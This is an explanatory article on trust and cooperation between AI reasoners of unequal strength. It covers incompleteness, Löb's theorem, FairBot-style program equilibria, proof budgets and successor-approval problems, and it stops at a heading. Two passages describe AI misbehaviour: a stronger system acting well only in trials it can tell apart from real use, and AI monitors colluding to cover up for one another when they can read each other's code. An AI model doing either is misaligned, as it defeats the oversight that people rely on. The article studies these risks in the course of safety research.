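# Trust and cooperation between AI systems of unequal reasoning strength

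## What makes one reasoner stronger than another, and what trust between them requires

When AI systems deal with one another, one usually reasons better than the other. The study of trust between unequal reasoners asks when the weaker system has good reason to rely on or cooperate with the stronger, and when the stronger has good reason to rely on the weaker. Several fields contribute. Logicians study what one set of axioms can prove about another. Complexity theorists study how a computer with little time can check the claims of one with much more. Game theorists study players who predict each other, and machine-learning researchers run experiments on pairs of language models in which one is clearly more capable.

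A reasoner relies on another when it does something that will turn out badly if the other errs or cheats, such as building on the other's proof without redoing it, or making a concession before the other has made its own. The weaker side needs the stronger side because it can't redo the stronger side's work, so it has to find some other reason for confidence. The stronger side may be able to predict the weaker side perfectly and still miss a good bargain, because the weaker side can't tell an honest offer from a trap and turns down both.

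### Four senses of strength

Reasoning strength is what a system can work out, and researchers measure it in at least four ways.

A reasoner may be stronger because it starts from more axioms. Its axioms limit what it could prove, even with unlimited time.

A reasoner reaches the limits of its computing power sooner. Any real machine stops after some number of steps, so a program that searches for proofs can only search up to some length, called its proof budget.

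In games, a stronger player is often one that models its opponent more deeply. A shallow player might assume that the opponent will repeat its last move. A deeper player predicts how the opponent will respond to the player's own habits, and an even deeper one allows for an opponent who is making the same kind of prediction.

No list of axioms describes how a trained model reasons, so researchers mostly compare models by their test scores. The capability gap between two models is the difference in their measured performance, which depends on the test. The same two models may be far apart in mathematics but equal in bargaining. Unlike a set of axioms, a score also doesn't establish a firm limit on what a model can do.

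A reasoner can be stronger in one of these senses and weaker in another. Suppose program A has all of program B's axioms plus one that doesn't follow from them, but gives up on any proof longer than a thousand symbols, while B can work through a billion. A can prove the extra axiom in one line, and B will never prove it, however long it runs. But if the only known way to prove what number a simple routine prints at its millionth step is to write out every step, B can find the answer and A can't, because the proof exceeds A's limit. Opponent modelling is a separate ability. A program a few lines long that holds a copy of B's code can predict B by running the copy, provided it has as much time as B takes, but it would fail any mathematics test.

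### Formal systems and what they can prove about themselves

Strength in axioms is the kind of reasoning strength with the most precise theory. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. This requirement matters a good deal for trust because it means a machine can check whether a series of statements is a proof without any information about how it was found.

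A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system is always consistent, since a statement and its negation can't both be true, but a consistent system need not be sound. Inconsistency makes a system useless, because the ordinary rules of logic allow every statement to be proved from a contradiction.

The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a system for reasoning about the whole numbers. Its axioms cover adding one, addition, multiplication and induction: if 0 has some property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Kurt Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as numbers, which turns "PA is consistent" into a claim about numbers, Con(PA). One can then ask whether PA proves it.

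No consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For any such system F, Gödel constructed a sentence G that F proves equivalent to "F contains no proof of G". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which is equivalent to the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G. F contains enough arithmetic to carry out this argument, so it proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

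A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so the proof would not show whether the system was trustworthy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theorem concerns only what F can derive, and leaves open whether some other convincing argument shows that F is consistent. Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is consistent.

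One can take Con(PA) as a new axiom, which gives PA+1. Adding the consistency of PA+1 as a further axiom gives PA+2, and so on without end. PA+1 proves in a single line that PA is consistent. PA can't prove that PA+1 is consistent, since that proof would also cover PA, whose axioms PA+1 contains. Each theory can prove the consistency of those below it, but not of itself or any above it. Yet if PA is sound, all the others are too. Con(PA) is then true, so PA+1 has only true axioms and is sound, and the same argument applies at every later step. In that case, a reasoner limited to PA still can't prove that the stronger ones are sound, although they are. Someone with real doubts about PA would also get little reassurance from PA+1, which assumes everything PA does and more.

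The theorem also supplies a consistent system that isn't sound. Take PA and add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it can't prove the opposite of that axiom, so the addition causes no contradiction. Yet the axiom is false. A reasoner built on this system would never contradict itself and would still be wrong, so consistency alone is too little to ask of a reasoner whose theorems one means to act on. What one needs is the inference from "this system proves A" to "A is true". Logicians call that a reflection principle, and a system that could prove it about itself for every A would thereby prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. (Löb's theorem settles exactly which cases a system can prove about itself.)

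### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Logic covers reliance on what another reasoner asserts. Reliance on what another reasoner will do needs a game, and most of the theory uses the same one. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists at Stanford, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two suspects sit in separate cells. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by testifying. In points, with player 1's payoff first:

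| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-shot version, the players play once and never meet again. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does, in this case by one point. Player 2 faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, though both would have gotten 2 by cooperating. LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes mutual defection as the game's only Nash equilibrium (the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone).

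Cleverness doesn't help players cooperate in this game, since a brilliant player and a dull one can both see from the table that defecting gives the higher payoff. Confidence in the other player doesn't help either, because someone quite sure that the other will cooperate gains 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating.

A link between the two players' moves can help. Suppose a player's opponent cooperates with probability *a* if the player cooperates and *b* if the player defects. Cooperating then yields the player 2*a* on average, and defecting yields 3*b* + (1 − *b*), or 1 + 2*b*. Cooperating is better when *a* − *b* is more than one half. The difference is zero for prisoners in separate cells, but it need not be for computer programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) deals with a single round between algorithms that can read each other's source code, so one program's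 move can depend on what the other would do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers the same game for programs with limited resources. Unequal strength matters here because the link depends on each side being able to work out enough about the other.

### Finding an answer and checking one

The weaker reasoner's best hope is often that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, the obvious way to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 is to try the primes in order. The first 23, from 2 to 83, all fail, and the 24th, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. A person given the answer "89 times 97" can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to trust whoever supplied it.

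With larger numbers the difference becomes enormous. RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number for RSA encryption, whose security depends on factoring being hard. Weis (2026) published its two factors in *RSA-896*, having found them on 19 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 graphics processors running for the full ten days. Checking the answer means multiplying two 135-digit numbers, which takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications by the method taught in school. A person could do this with a pencil in a few days, and a computer does it in almost no time. A partial check takes a minute. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 does end in 391. A wrong pair could pass this partial check by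 luck, but it would fail the full multiplication.

Nobody has proved that finding a solution is harder in general than checking one. This is the P versus NP problem, which Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes as the question whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96% (Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*) on 24 November 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of a related algebraic conjecture. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether factoring is hard, since a fast method for that one problem might still exist.

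Uncertainty about whether factoring is hard affects only some kinds of trust. It doesn't matter to someone checking the factors of RSA-896, who only needs multiplication to be easy. But someone keeping a secret with RSA needs factoring to stay out of reach of every adversary, including those far more capable than today's. This assumes a limit on what the stronger side can do, which is risky to assume carelessly. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed to the US government discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Tangermann (2026) noted in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company had publicly announced a break of RSA by the following day.

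Many claims cannot be checked with a calculation as short as a multiplication. For example, it may be easy to measure a delivery route but very hard to confirm that no shorter route exists. Interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the party making the claim, let a weak checker test more kinds of claims.

### Grounds for reliance

A proof or a check is the most demanding basis for reliance, but it requires the fewest assumptions about the other party. The weaker reasoner examines the proof or answer itself, so it can accept a correct answer from a known liar. It still has to assume that its checking procedure works and that it checked the statement it cares about. When the prover is much cleverer than the checker, there is a real risk that the checker will accept a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem.

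When there is nothing to check, an incentive may be enough. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma posts a deposit and forfeits 2 points for defecting, defection yields 1 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while cooperation yields 2 and 0. Cooperation is then dominant, as it is with any forfeit above 1 point. The weaker player doesn't need to follow the stronger player's reasoning, but it has to be right about what the stronger player wants, and someone has to notice a defection and collect the forfeit. A strong enough player might find a way to defect without being noticed.

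In ordinary life, people most often base trust on a track record, but this is probably the weakest basis for trust when one system reasons much better than the other. A hundred clean results can't rule out a 3% failure rate with much confidence, because a system that fails that often still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through a hundred independent trials without a failure. A larger problem is that a track record is only a good guide if the next case resembles the earlier ones. A stronger system may be able to tell a trial from real use, and behave well in the trials for that reason.

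Most actual arrangements mix these grounds. An employer checks some of an accountant's figures, goes by references for the rest, and counts on the accountant's fear of losing the licence. To see what holds such a mixture together, it helps to put four questions to it:

1. What does the weaker side check? For RSA-896 it is a product. Elsewhere it may be a proof, a program's source code or a sample of past answers.
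2. What does the weaker side assume? This covers whatever it can't check, such as the soundness of a stronger set of axioms or the other side's wish to avoid a penalty.
3. What does the stronger side gain or give up? Weis gained a result that anyone can confirm, and had to publish the factors to get it. In a game the stronger side may have to forgo the extra point from defecting.
4. What happens as the gap widens? The multiplication that confirms a factoring is the same whoever found the factors. A penalty loses its force once the stronger side can avoid detection.

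## Programs that prove their opponent will cooperate, using different axioms

In the open-source Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before cooperating or defecting. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the study of such games open-source game theory. The paper considers institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws.

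A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get more by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect form one. When programs can read each other's code, both players can also cooperate in equilibrium.

The simplest approach uses CliqueBot, which J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described in the 1980s. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies get 2 points each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1 because CliqueBot defects against it. CliqueBot only has to compare two texts, and it never cooperates with a defector. But it also defects against a copy of itself with one extra blank line, or a translation into another programming language. It therefore can't produce cooperation between reasoners of unequal strength, because their code always differs.

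### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mihály Barasz and five co-authors, uses proofs about an opponent's behaviour instead of comparing program texts. Its FairBot searches for a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, since a player facing FairBot can get 2 by cooperating but never more. For now the search has no length limit, so FairBot is a mathematical definition and not yet a runnable program.

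Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, by Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. This isn't obvious from their code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and the other's move depends on the same kind of search for a proof, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code.

The theorem applies to any formal system S that includes PA and any sentence φ. If S proves "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S proves φ. In other words, S can prove that its own proofs of φ are reliable only if it also proves φ.

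Löb's theorem has a short proof from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose S proves "if S proves φ, then φ", and let T be S with "φ is false" added as an axiom. T proves that S has no proof of φ, since φ would otherwise be true. S has no proof of φ exactly when T is consistent, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T must then be inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts S, so S proves φ.

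The two FairBots can use different axioms. Suppose FairBot 1 searches for proofs in a system S1 and FairBot 2 in a system S2. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". FairBot 1 cooperates if S1 proves B, and FairBot 2 cooperates if S2 proves A. The argument requires a common system S that includes PA, so that Löb's theorem applies to it. S1 and S2 must prove everything that S proves, and S must prove that they do.

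1. S proves: if S proves "A and B", then S proves A and S proves B. (Each half follows from the whole in one more step.)
2. S proves: if S proves A, then S2 proves A, and if S proves B, then S1 proves B. (S can prove that the other systems have all its theorems.)
3. S proves: if S2 proves A, then B, and if S1 proves B, then A. (This is how the two programs work.)
4. S proves: if S proves "A and B", then A and B. (Chain lines 1 to 3 together.)
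5. S proves "A and B". (Apply Löb's theorem to line 4.)
6. S1 proves B, and S2 proves A. (Both systems have all the theorems of S.)

Both searches succeed, so both programs cooperate.

The paper's example pairs a FairBot that uses PA+1 with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". These systems contradict each other, since PA+1 has "PA is consistent" as an axiom. But both contain PA, and PA can prove that any PA proof is also a proof in each larger system. PA therefore serves as S, and the two FairBots cooperate. The same argument works for a FairBot that uses PA and one that uses PA+1,000,000, even though the weaker program can't prove that the stronger one's axioms are consistent.

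The derivation does not assume that S1 or S2 is sound, but a FairBot that uses an unsound system can be exploited. For example, an opponent might search PA for a contradiction and cooperate only if it finds one. If PA is consistent, this opponent searches forever, which counts as defection. The FairBot with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove in a few lines that the opponent will find a contradiction and cooperate, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0, while the opponent gets 3. The FairBot that uses PA+1 has no such proof and defects.

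A program can therefore get cooperation from a partner with false axioms, as long as both sets of axioms include enough of the same arithmetic. It is safe from other opponents only if its own axioms are true, which no partner can check for it.

### PrudentBot's second test

FairBot gives away points to CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 2 points by cooperating and could get 3 by defecting. The paper argues against seeing this as mere decency, using the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it is effectively playing CooperateBot. Even so, nobody would return the favor by going out and infecting their friends.

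The improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

The DefectBot test needs the stronger system, PA+1, because it depends on a proof search failing. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. A proof that FairBot defects would therefore establish that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same explanation for every program of this type, including PrudentBot. If PrudentBot used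 PA for both tests, it would defect against its own copy. PA+1 can easily prove that FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, and PA can prove that PA+1 has these proofs. PrudentBot's remaining test is then the same as FairBot's, so by Löb's theorem it cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy.

The DefectBot test can use a much stronger system than PA+1. Suppose one PrudentBot uses PA+*a* to look for a proof that its partner cooperates and PA+*b* for the DefectBot test, while its partner uses PA+*c* and PA+*d* for the same two tasks. To show that the partner defects against DefectBot, the first program must prove that PA+*c* is consistent, so *b* must be greater than *c*. Likewise, *d* must be greater than *a*. If both conditions hold, the two cooperate. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency.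 If the first program uses PA+100 for its DefectBot test instead, the two cooperate.

Raising *b* doesn't make PrudentBot less safe, because it still needs a proof that its partner cooperates, but raising *a* prevents it from cooperating with any PrudentBot whose DefectBot test is too weak for the higher *a*. A reasoner with very strong axioms can therefore cooperate with more PrudentBots if it uses those axioms for the DefectBot test and bases its own cooperation on axioms that weaker partners share.

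### A cooperator that weaker programs can't recognise

No program does at least as well as every other program against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. An opponent can also reward foolishness, for example by cooperating only with programs that PA proves will cooperate with DefectBot. The researchers doubt that such opponents would arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory way to exclude them when defining an optimal program.

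Another obstacle arises even without spite. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents, which means that their moves depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent moves against them and against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it looks at the opponent's text. WaitFairBot_K is a modal agent that cooperates if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, then PA+K is consistent, so WaitFairBot_K in fact follows the same rule as a FairBot that uses PA+K. But to prove that WaitFairBot_K will cooperate, an opponent has to prove that PA+K is consistent.

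Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* sketches the proof, which uses a standard model of provability. The model has levels numbered from 0, and a statement counts as provable at one level if it holds at all lower levels. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every statement counts as provable there, as if PA were inconsistent. PA+K counts as consistent only from level K+1 upwards. The programs' actual moves are the ones they make at all sufficiently high levels.

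By definition, WaitFairBot_K defects at levels 0 to K, as DefectBot would. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from some level *n* upwards, and let K be greater than *n*. X's move at level K depends only on the levels below, where WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot act alike, so X defects. WaitFairBot_K can first cooperate at level K+1, but only if X cooperated at level K, so it defects again. Since WaitFairBot_K still acts like DefectBot, X also keeps defecting, and by the same reasoning both defect at every higher level.

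This failure comes from the kind of fact on which the stronger program bases its move. The gap in axioms doesn't explain it, since a FairBot that uses PA+K cooperates with an ordinary FairBot however large K is. FairBot cooperates because a proof exists, and a weaker program can derive what follows from that. WaitFairBot_K also requires that no contradiction exists in PA+K, which only a stronger system can prove. The LessWrong discussion *yet more modal combat* gives a smaller example, a program called Explobot that cooperates only after a search in a weak system has failed. If that system is PA, Explobot and a PA FairBot both defect, because the FairBot can't prove that the search fails.

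The weaker program can also add axioms. A FairBot that uses PA+*n* cooperates with WaitFairBot_K if *n* is greater than K, as one can check with the same chain of levels. But it then loses cooperation with the ordinary PrudentBot, whose DefectBot test can't establish that PA+*n* is consistent. It also still fails to cooperate with a WaitFairBot that has a large enough K.

### Limited proof budgets

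FairBot_k is a FairBot limited to proofs of at most *k* symbols. When two copies meet, each has to find a proof about a search as long as its own. Critch (2016) showed that such a proof can still fit within the limit, by proving a bounded form of Löb's theorem.

This form concerns a statement φ(*k*) that mentions the budget *k*. Suppose a system proves that, for every *k* above some number, if φ(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then φ(*k*) is true. Then there is a threshold above which φ(*k*) always has a proof of at most *k* symbols. If φ(*k*) is "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy", the condition follows from FairBot_k's definition. Two copies therefore cooperate at every budget above the threshold.

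Critch's result also covers two programs with different budgets, *m* and *n*. They cooperate whenever both budgets are above a threshold, however far apart they are, because both programs can find a short enough proof. A statement about the opponent has to include the opponent's budget, and no proof is shorter than the statement it proves, so Critch lets a program search further when the opponent's code is longer. The adjustment is small unless the gap is enormous, since even a budget of 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits to write.

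If the weaker program's budget is too small to find the proof that its opponent will cooperate, it defects. The stronger program is unexploitable, so it defects too, and its extra budget doesn't help it.

Limited budgets also rule out the opponent that exploited the unsound FairBot, because that opponent had to search forever. When a program is certain to stop, PA can prove which move it makes by writing out the whole run, so a consistent system that includes PA can't prove that it makes a different one. FairBot is therefore safe against such opponents if its axioms are consistent, even if some of them are false.

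Nobody knows how large the threshold is. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey written to recruit mathematicians, Levine (2026) poses the open problem of finding how many symbols the bounded Löb argument needs. Levine writes that to get a number for FairBot_k, someone has to choose a specific system and establish a condition called "internal domination" (roughly, the system itself must be able to prove that the budget outgrows what the argument needs). They can then calculate the threshold using what Levine calls the "repaired cooperation argument".

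For the bounded theorem, Critch had assumed that a system can confirm a proof of a given length with another proof whose length is at most proportional to it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) instead proved a weaker bound for a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the moves. Under this bound, the length of the confirming proof grows at most as the 16th power of the original proof's length. They then showed that this is enough for Löb's theorem and for cooperation between two copies of FairBot_k. Their proof still gives no figure for the threshold.

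By a rough calculation, such a bound could give a threshold of about *k* = 3.5 × 10^32. This assumes that the proof to be confirmed is only log₂ *k* symbols long and ignores all constant factors. Confirming it could then take (log₂ *k*)^16 symbols, which stays below *k* only above that threshold. The true threshold could be far smaller, because the 16th power is only an upper limit.

Finding the proof is also difficult. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of length 100, so a program can't try them all even at that budget. Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do without running the searches. A stronger partner might help by supplying the proof, since FairBot_k can stop searching as soon as it has a valid one. Levine suggests starting with a much weaker system and two simple programs, and recording the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

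### What the computer-checked results settle

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and about 96,000 of those lines are for the bound on confirming proofs. The researchers chose the definitions and the statements to prove, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. To accept the results, a reader has to trust Lean and a library of logic, and check that ten definitions mean what they should.

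The work corrected an example from Critch and colleagues in which a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. By Löb's theorem, it defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once its budget is large enough.

Duclaux and colleagues also solved an open problem about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. CupodBot is FairBot_k with the two moves swapped. Swapping the moves in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so when the two programs meet with equal budgets, their searches either both succeed or both fail, and either way they make opposite moves. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and loses. This happens at every shared budget, so increasing the budget doesn't protect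 a program that cooperates by default.

They decided 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. Such a proof can be longer than the search's own length limit. One example involves a program that looks for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, making the proved statement false, which can't happen in a sound system. So the search fails and the program defects. If a proof of at most *k* symbols could always establish that a search had failed, one would establish that this program defects, and the program would have found it.

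This creates a problem for PrudentBot, whose DefectBot test requires such a proof. The unbounded version could use PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues built a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same budget for both tests. They found that its behaviour towards FairBot_k and a copy of itself depends on the open question of whether a system can prove "there is no contradiction of up to *n* symbols" in about *n* symbols. If the proofs PrudentBot needs fit within its budget, it cooperates with both. Otherwise it defects against both, and they defect against it. FairBot_k's cooperation with a copy of itself doesn't depend on this question.

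### When programs know only part of the opponent's code

The proofs so far assume that each program receives the other's true and complete code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* itself calls this assumption artificial. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps its internal workings secret, so another system may only be able to ask it questions.

Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent is. A program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of their identity, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold called its caution level. Suppose FairBot_k has a caution level of 80%, and assigns 60% to a copy of itself, 25% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. It cooperates, because the first two add up to 85%. If the opponent is actually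 DefectBot, FairBot_k cooperates while DefectBot defects, so FairBot_k is no longer unexploitable.

Even a lot of information about the other player's program can fail to make cooperation possible. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, and neither player randomises, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. This can happen when a player sees only how the other's program behaves in tests, and that program can tell the tests from the actual game.

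The researchers tested eight programs, including FairBot_k, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. They varied transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, defining it as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes. Programs were likely to confuse opponents that behave alike in one set of runs, and opponents with similar code in the other. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common.

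At each caution level from 0.5 to 1, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a certain level of transparency and remained one at all higher levels:

| Caution level | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
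| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. With full transparency, both players used FairBot_k at least one-ninth of the time in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

The researchers see this cooperation as a danger when AI systems are supposed to check one another's work, because cooperating would then mean covering up for each other. Based on their results, limiting what such systems can learn about each other would make collusion harder.

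The clean thresholds in the table depend on an open question, whether proofs that a search failed fit within the budget. The table assumes they don't. If they do, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency. The experiments also gave both programs the same budget and the same kind of information about each other, so they don't cover a strong program that can see far more of a weak one than the weak one can see of it.

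## An agent deciding whether to hand over to a stronger successor

FairBot predicts a single move by a program whose code it can read. An agent that designs its own replacement has a harder job, because the replacement will make many decisions in situations the agent hasn't thought of. If the agent could work out all those decisions in advance, it would have little use for a smarter successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Engineers might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general will use strategies that nobody foresaw.

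The agent therefore has to judge the successor by how it makes decisions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this Vingean reflection in a 2015 paper of that name. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the paper, they focused on agents that use formal proofs because proof was the best available model of abstract reasoning, although they thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

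### What the agent has to prove

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. It has a default action and a component called the suggester, which may be very clever and doesn't have to be trusted. The suggester proposes an action, together with a proof in some formal system T that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. As long as T is sound, the agent never does worse than the default, however devious the suggester is.

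Now suppose the suggester proposes switching on a successor with the same design, faster hardware and a better suggester. The successor checks its proofs in a system T′. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor takes an action other than its default only if T′ proves that the action is good enough. (The agent can read this from the successor's code.)
2. Whatever T′ proves is true.
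3. So every action the successor takes will be good enough.

This argument doesn't mention any particular action, so it satisfies the Vingean principle. But the agent must prove line 2 in T, which it can't do if T′ is the same system as T.

### Why a system can't trust all its own proofs

Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every statement φ, including "0 = 1". T also proves that 0 and 1 are different, so it proves that it never proves 0 = 1. T therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

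By Löb's theorem, an agent that trusted all of T's proofs that an action is safe could prove that any action is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that such a machine can't verify a new version that uses the same axioms. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent and that carrying on could lead it to accept a false proof that happens to recommend the best possible action.

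### Trust that runs downwards

The simplest repair is to give the successor weaker axioms. Suppose the world follows known rules that a computer could simulate, and "safe" means that no disaster happens at any time step. PA+1 can then prove that any action PA proves safe is safe. If PA proved an action safe and a disaster followed at some step, say step 412, PA could also prove that the disaster happened by writing out the first 412 steps. PA would then be inconsistent, which contradicts the extra axiom of PA+1, that PA is consistent.

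An agent that uses PA+3 can start a chain of successors:

- The PA+3 agent approves a successor that uses PA+2, because "PA+2 is consistent" is one of its axioms.
- The PA+2 agent approves one that uses PA+1.
- The PA+1 agent approves one that uses PA.
- The PA agent can't approve another PA agent, because PA doesn't prove its own consistency.

Handing over counts as an action like any other, so the first agent needs to consider only its immediate successor. After three handovers, the chain reaches PA. The last agent could still approve a successor that uses a restricted form of induction, since PA proves such systems consistent, but this means giving up more axioms.

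Fallenstein and Soares worked through the same repair with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and with added axioms that cover every kind of statement. An agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself seven times, and one that starts at level one million also runs out of rewrites eventually. The missing axioms would seldom matter to a practical decision, so this limit is the main drawback.

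### More computing power or more axioms

A successor with weaker axioms can still have much more computing power than its predecessor. The predecessor has difficulty approving a successor that has the same axioms or additional ones.

If the axioms are the same, the agent could keep control and ask the faster machine to submit a proof for each action, making the machine just another suggester. The agent would need no general trust in T, and the machine's speed wouldn't matter as long as the proofs were short enough to check. But this is supervision, whereas in a real handover the agent accepts proofs it will never see, so it needs line 2 of the argument.

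The agent can prove a limited version of line 2. For any given action *b* and number N, PA proves that if "*b* is safe" has a PA proof of up to N symbols, then *b* is safe. The obvious method is to check every string of up to N symbols. If one of them is a proof, PA can use it to prove that *b* is safe, and if none is, the conditional is trivially true. But this method requires the agent to do the successor's search itself.

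Even supervision isn't enough when the successor uses more axioms than the agent. Suppose a PA+3 agent receives a PA+4 proof that *b* is safe. It can check that each line follows the rules, but the proof may use the axiom "PA+3 is consistent", which PA+3 can't prove. The agent can therefore conclude only that if PA+3 is consistent, then *b* is safe. To act on the result, it has to accept the new axiom without a proof.

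Human mathematicians accept such axioms all the time, which is one reason for doubting that the obstacle is real. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, attributes the obstacle to modelling agents as pure manipulators of symbols. One argument in the discussion of the post is that soundness is a norm rather than a theorem, meaning that if a system proves φ, then φ, as interpreted, ought to be true. A programmer could implement this norm by making the agent accept any successor that runs the same checker on the same axioms. The agent would then need no proof, but it still couldn't justify the rule to itself. The rule would also exclude successors with better axioms and might allow some bad decisions.

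### The procrastination paradox

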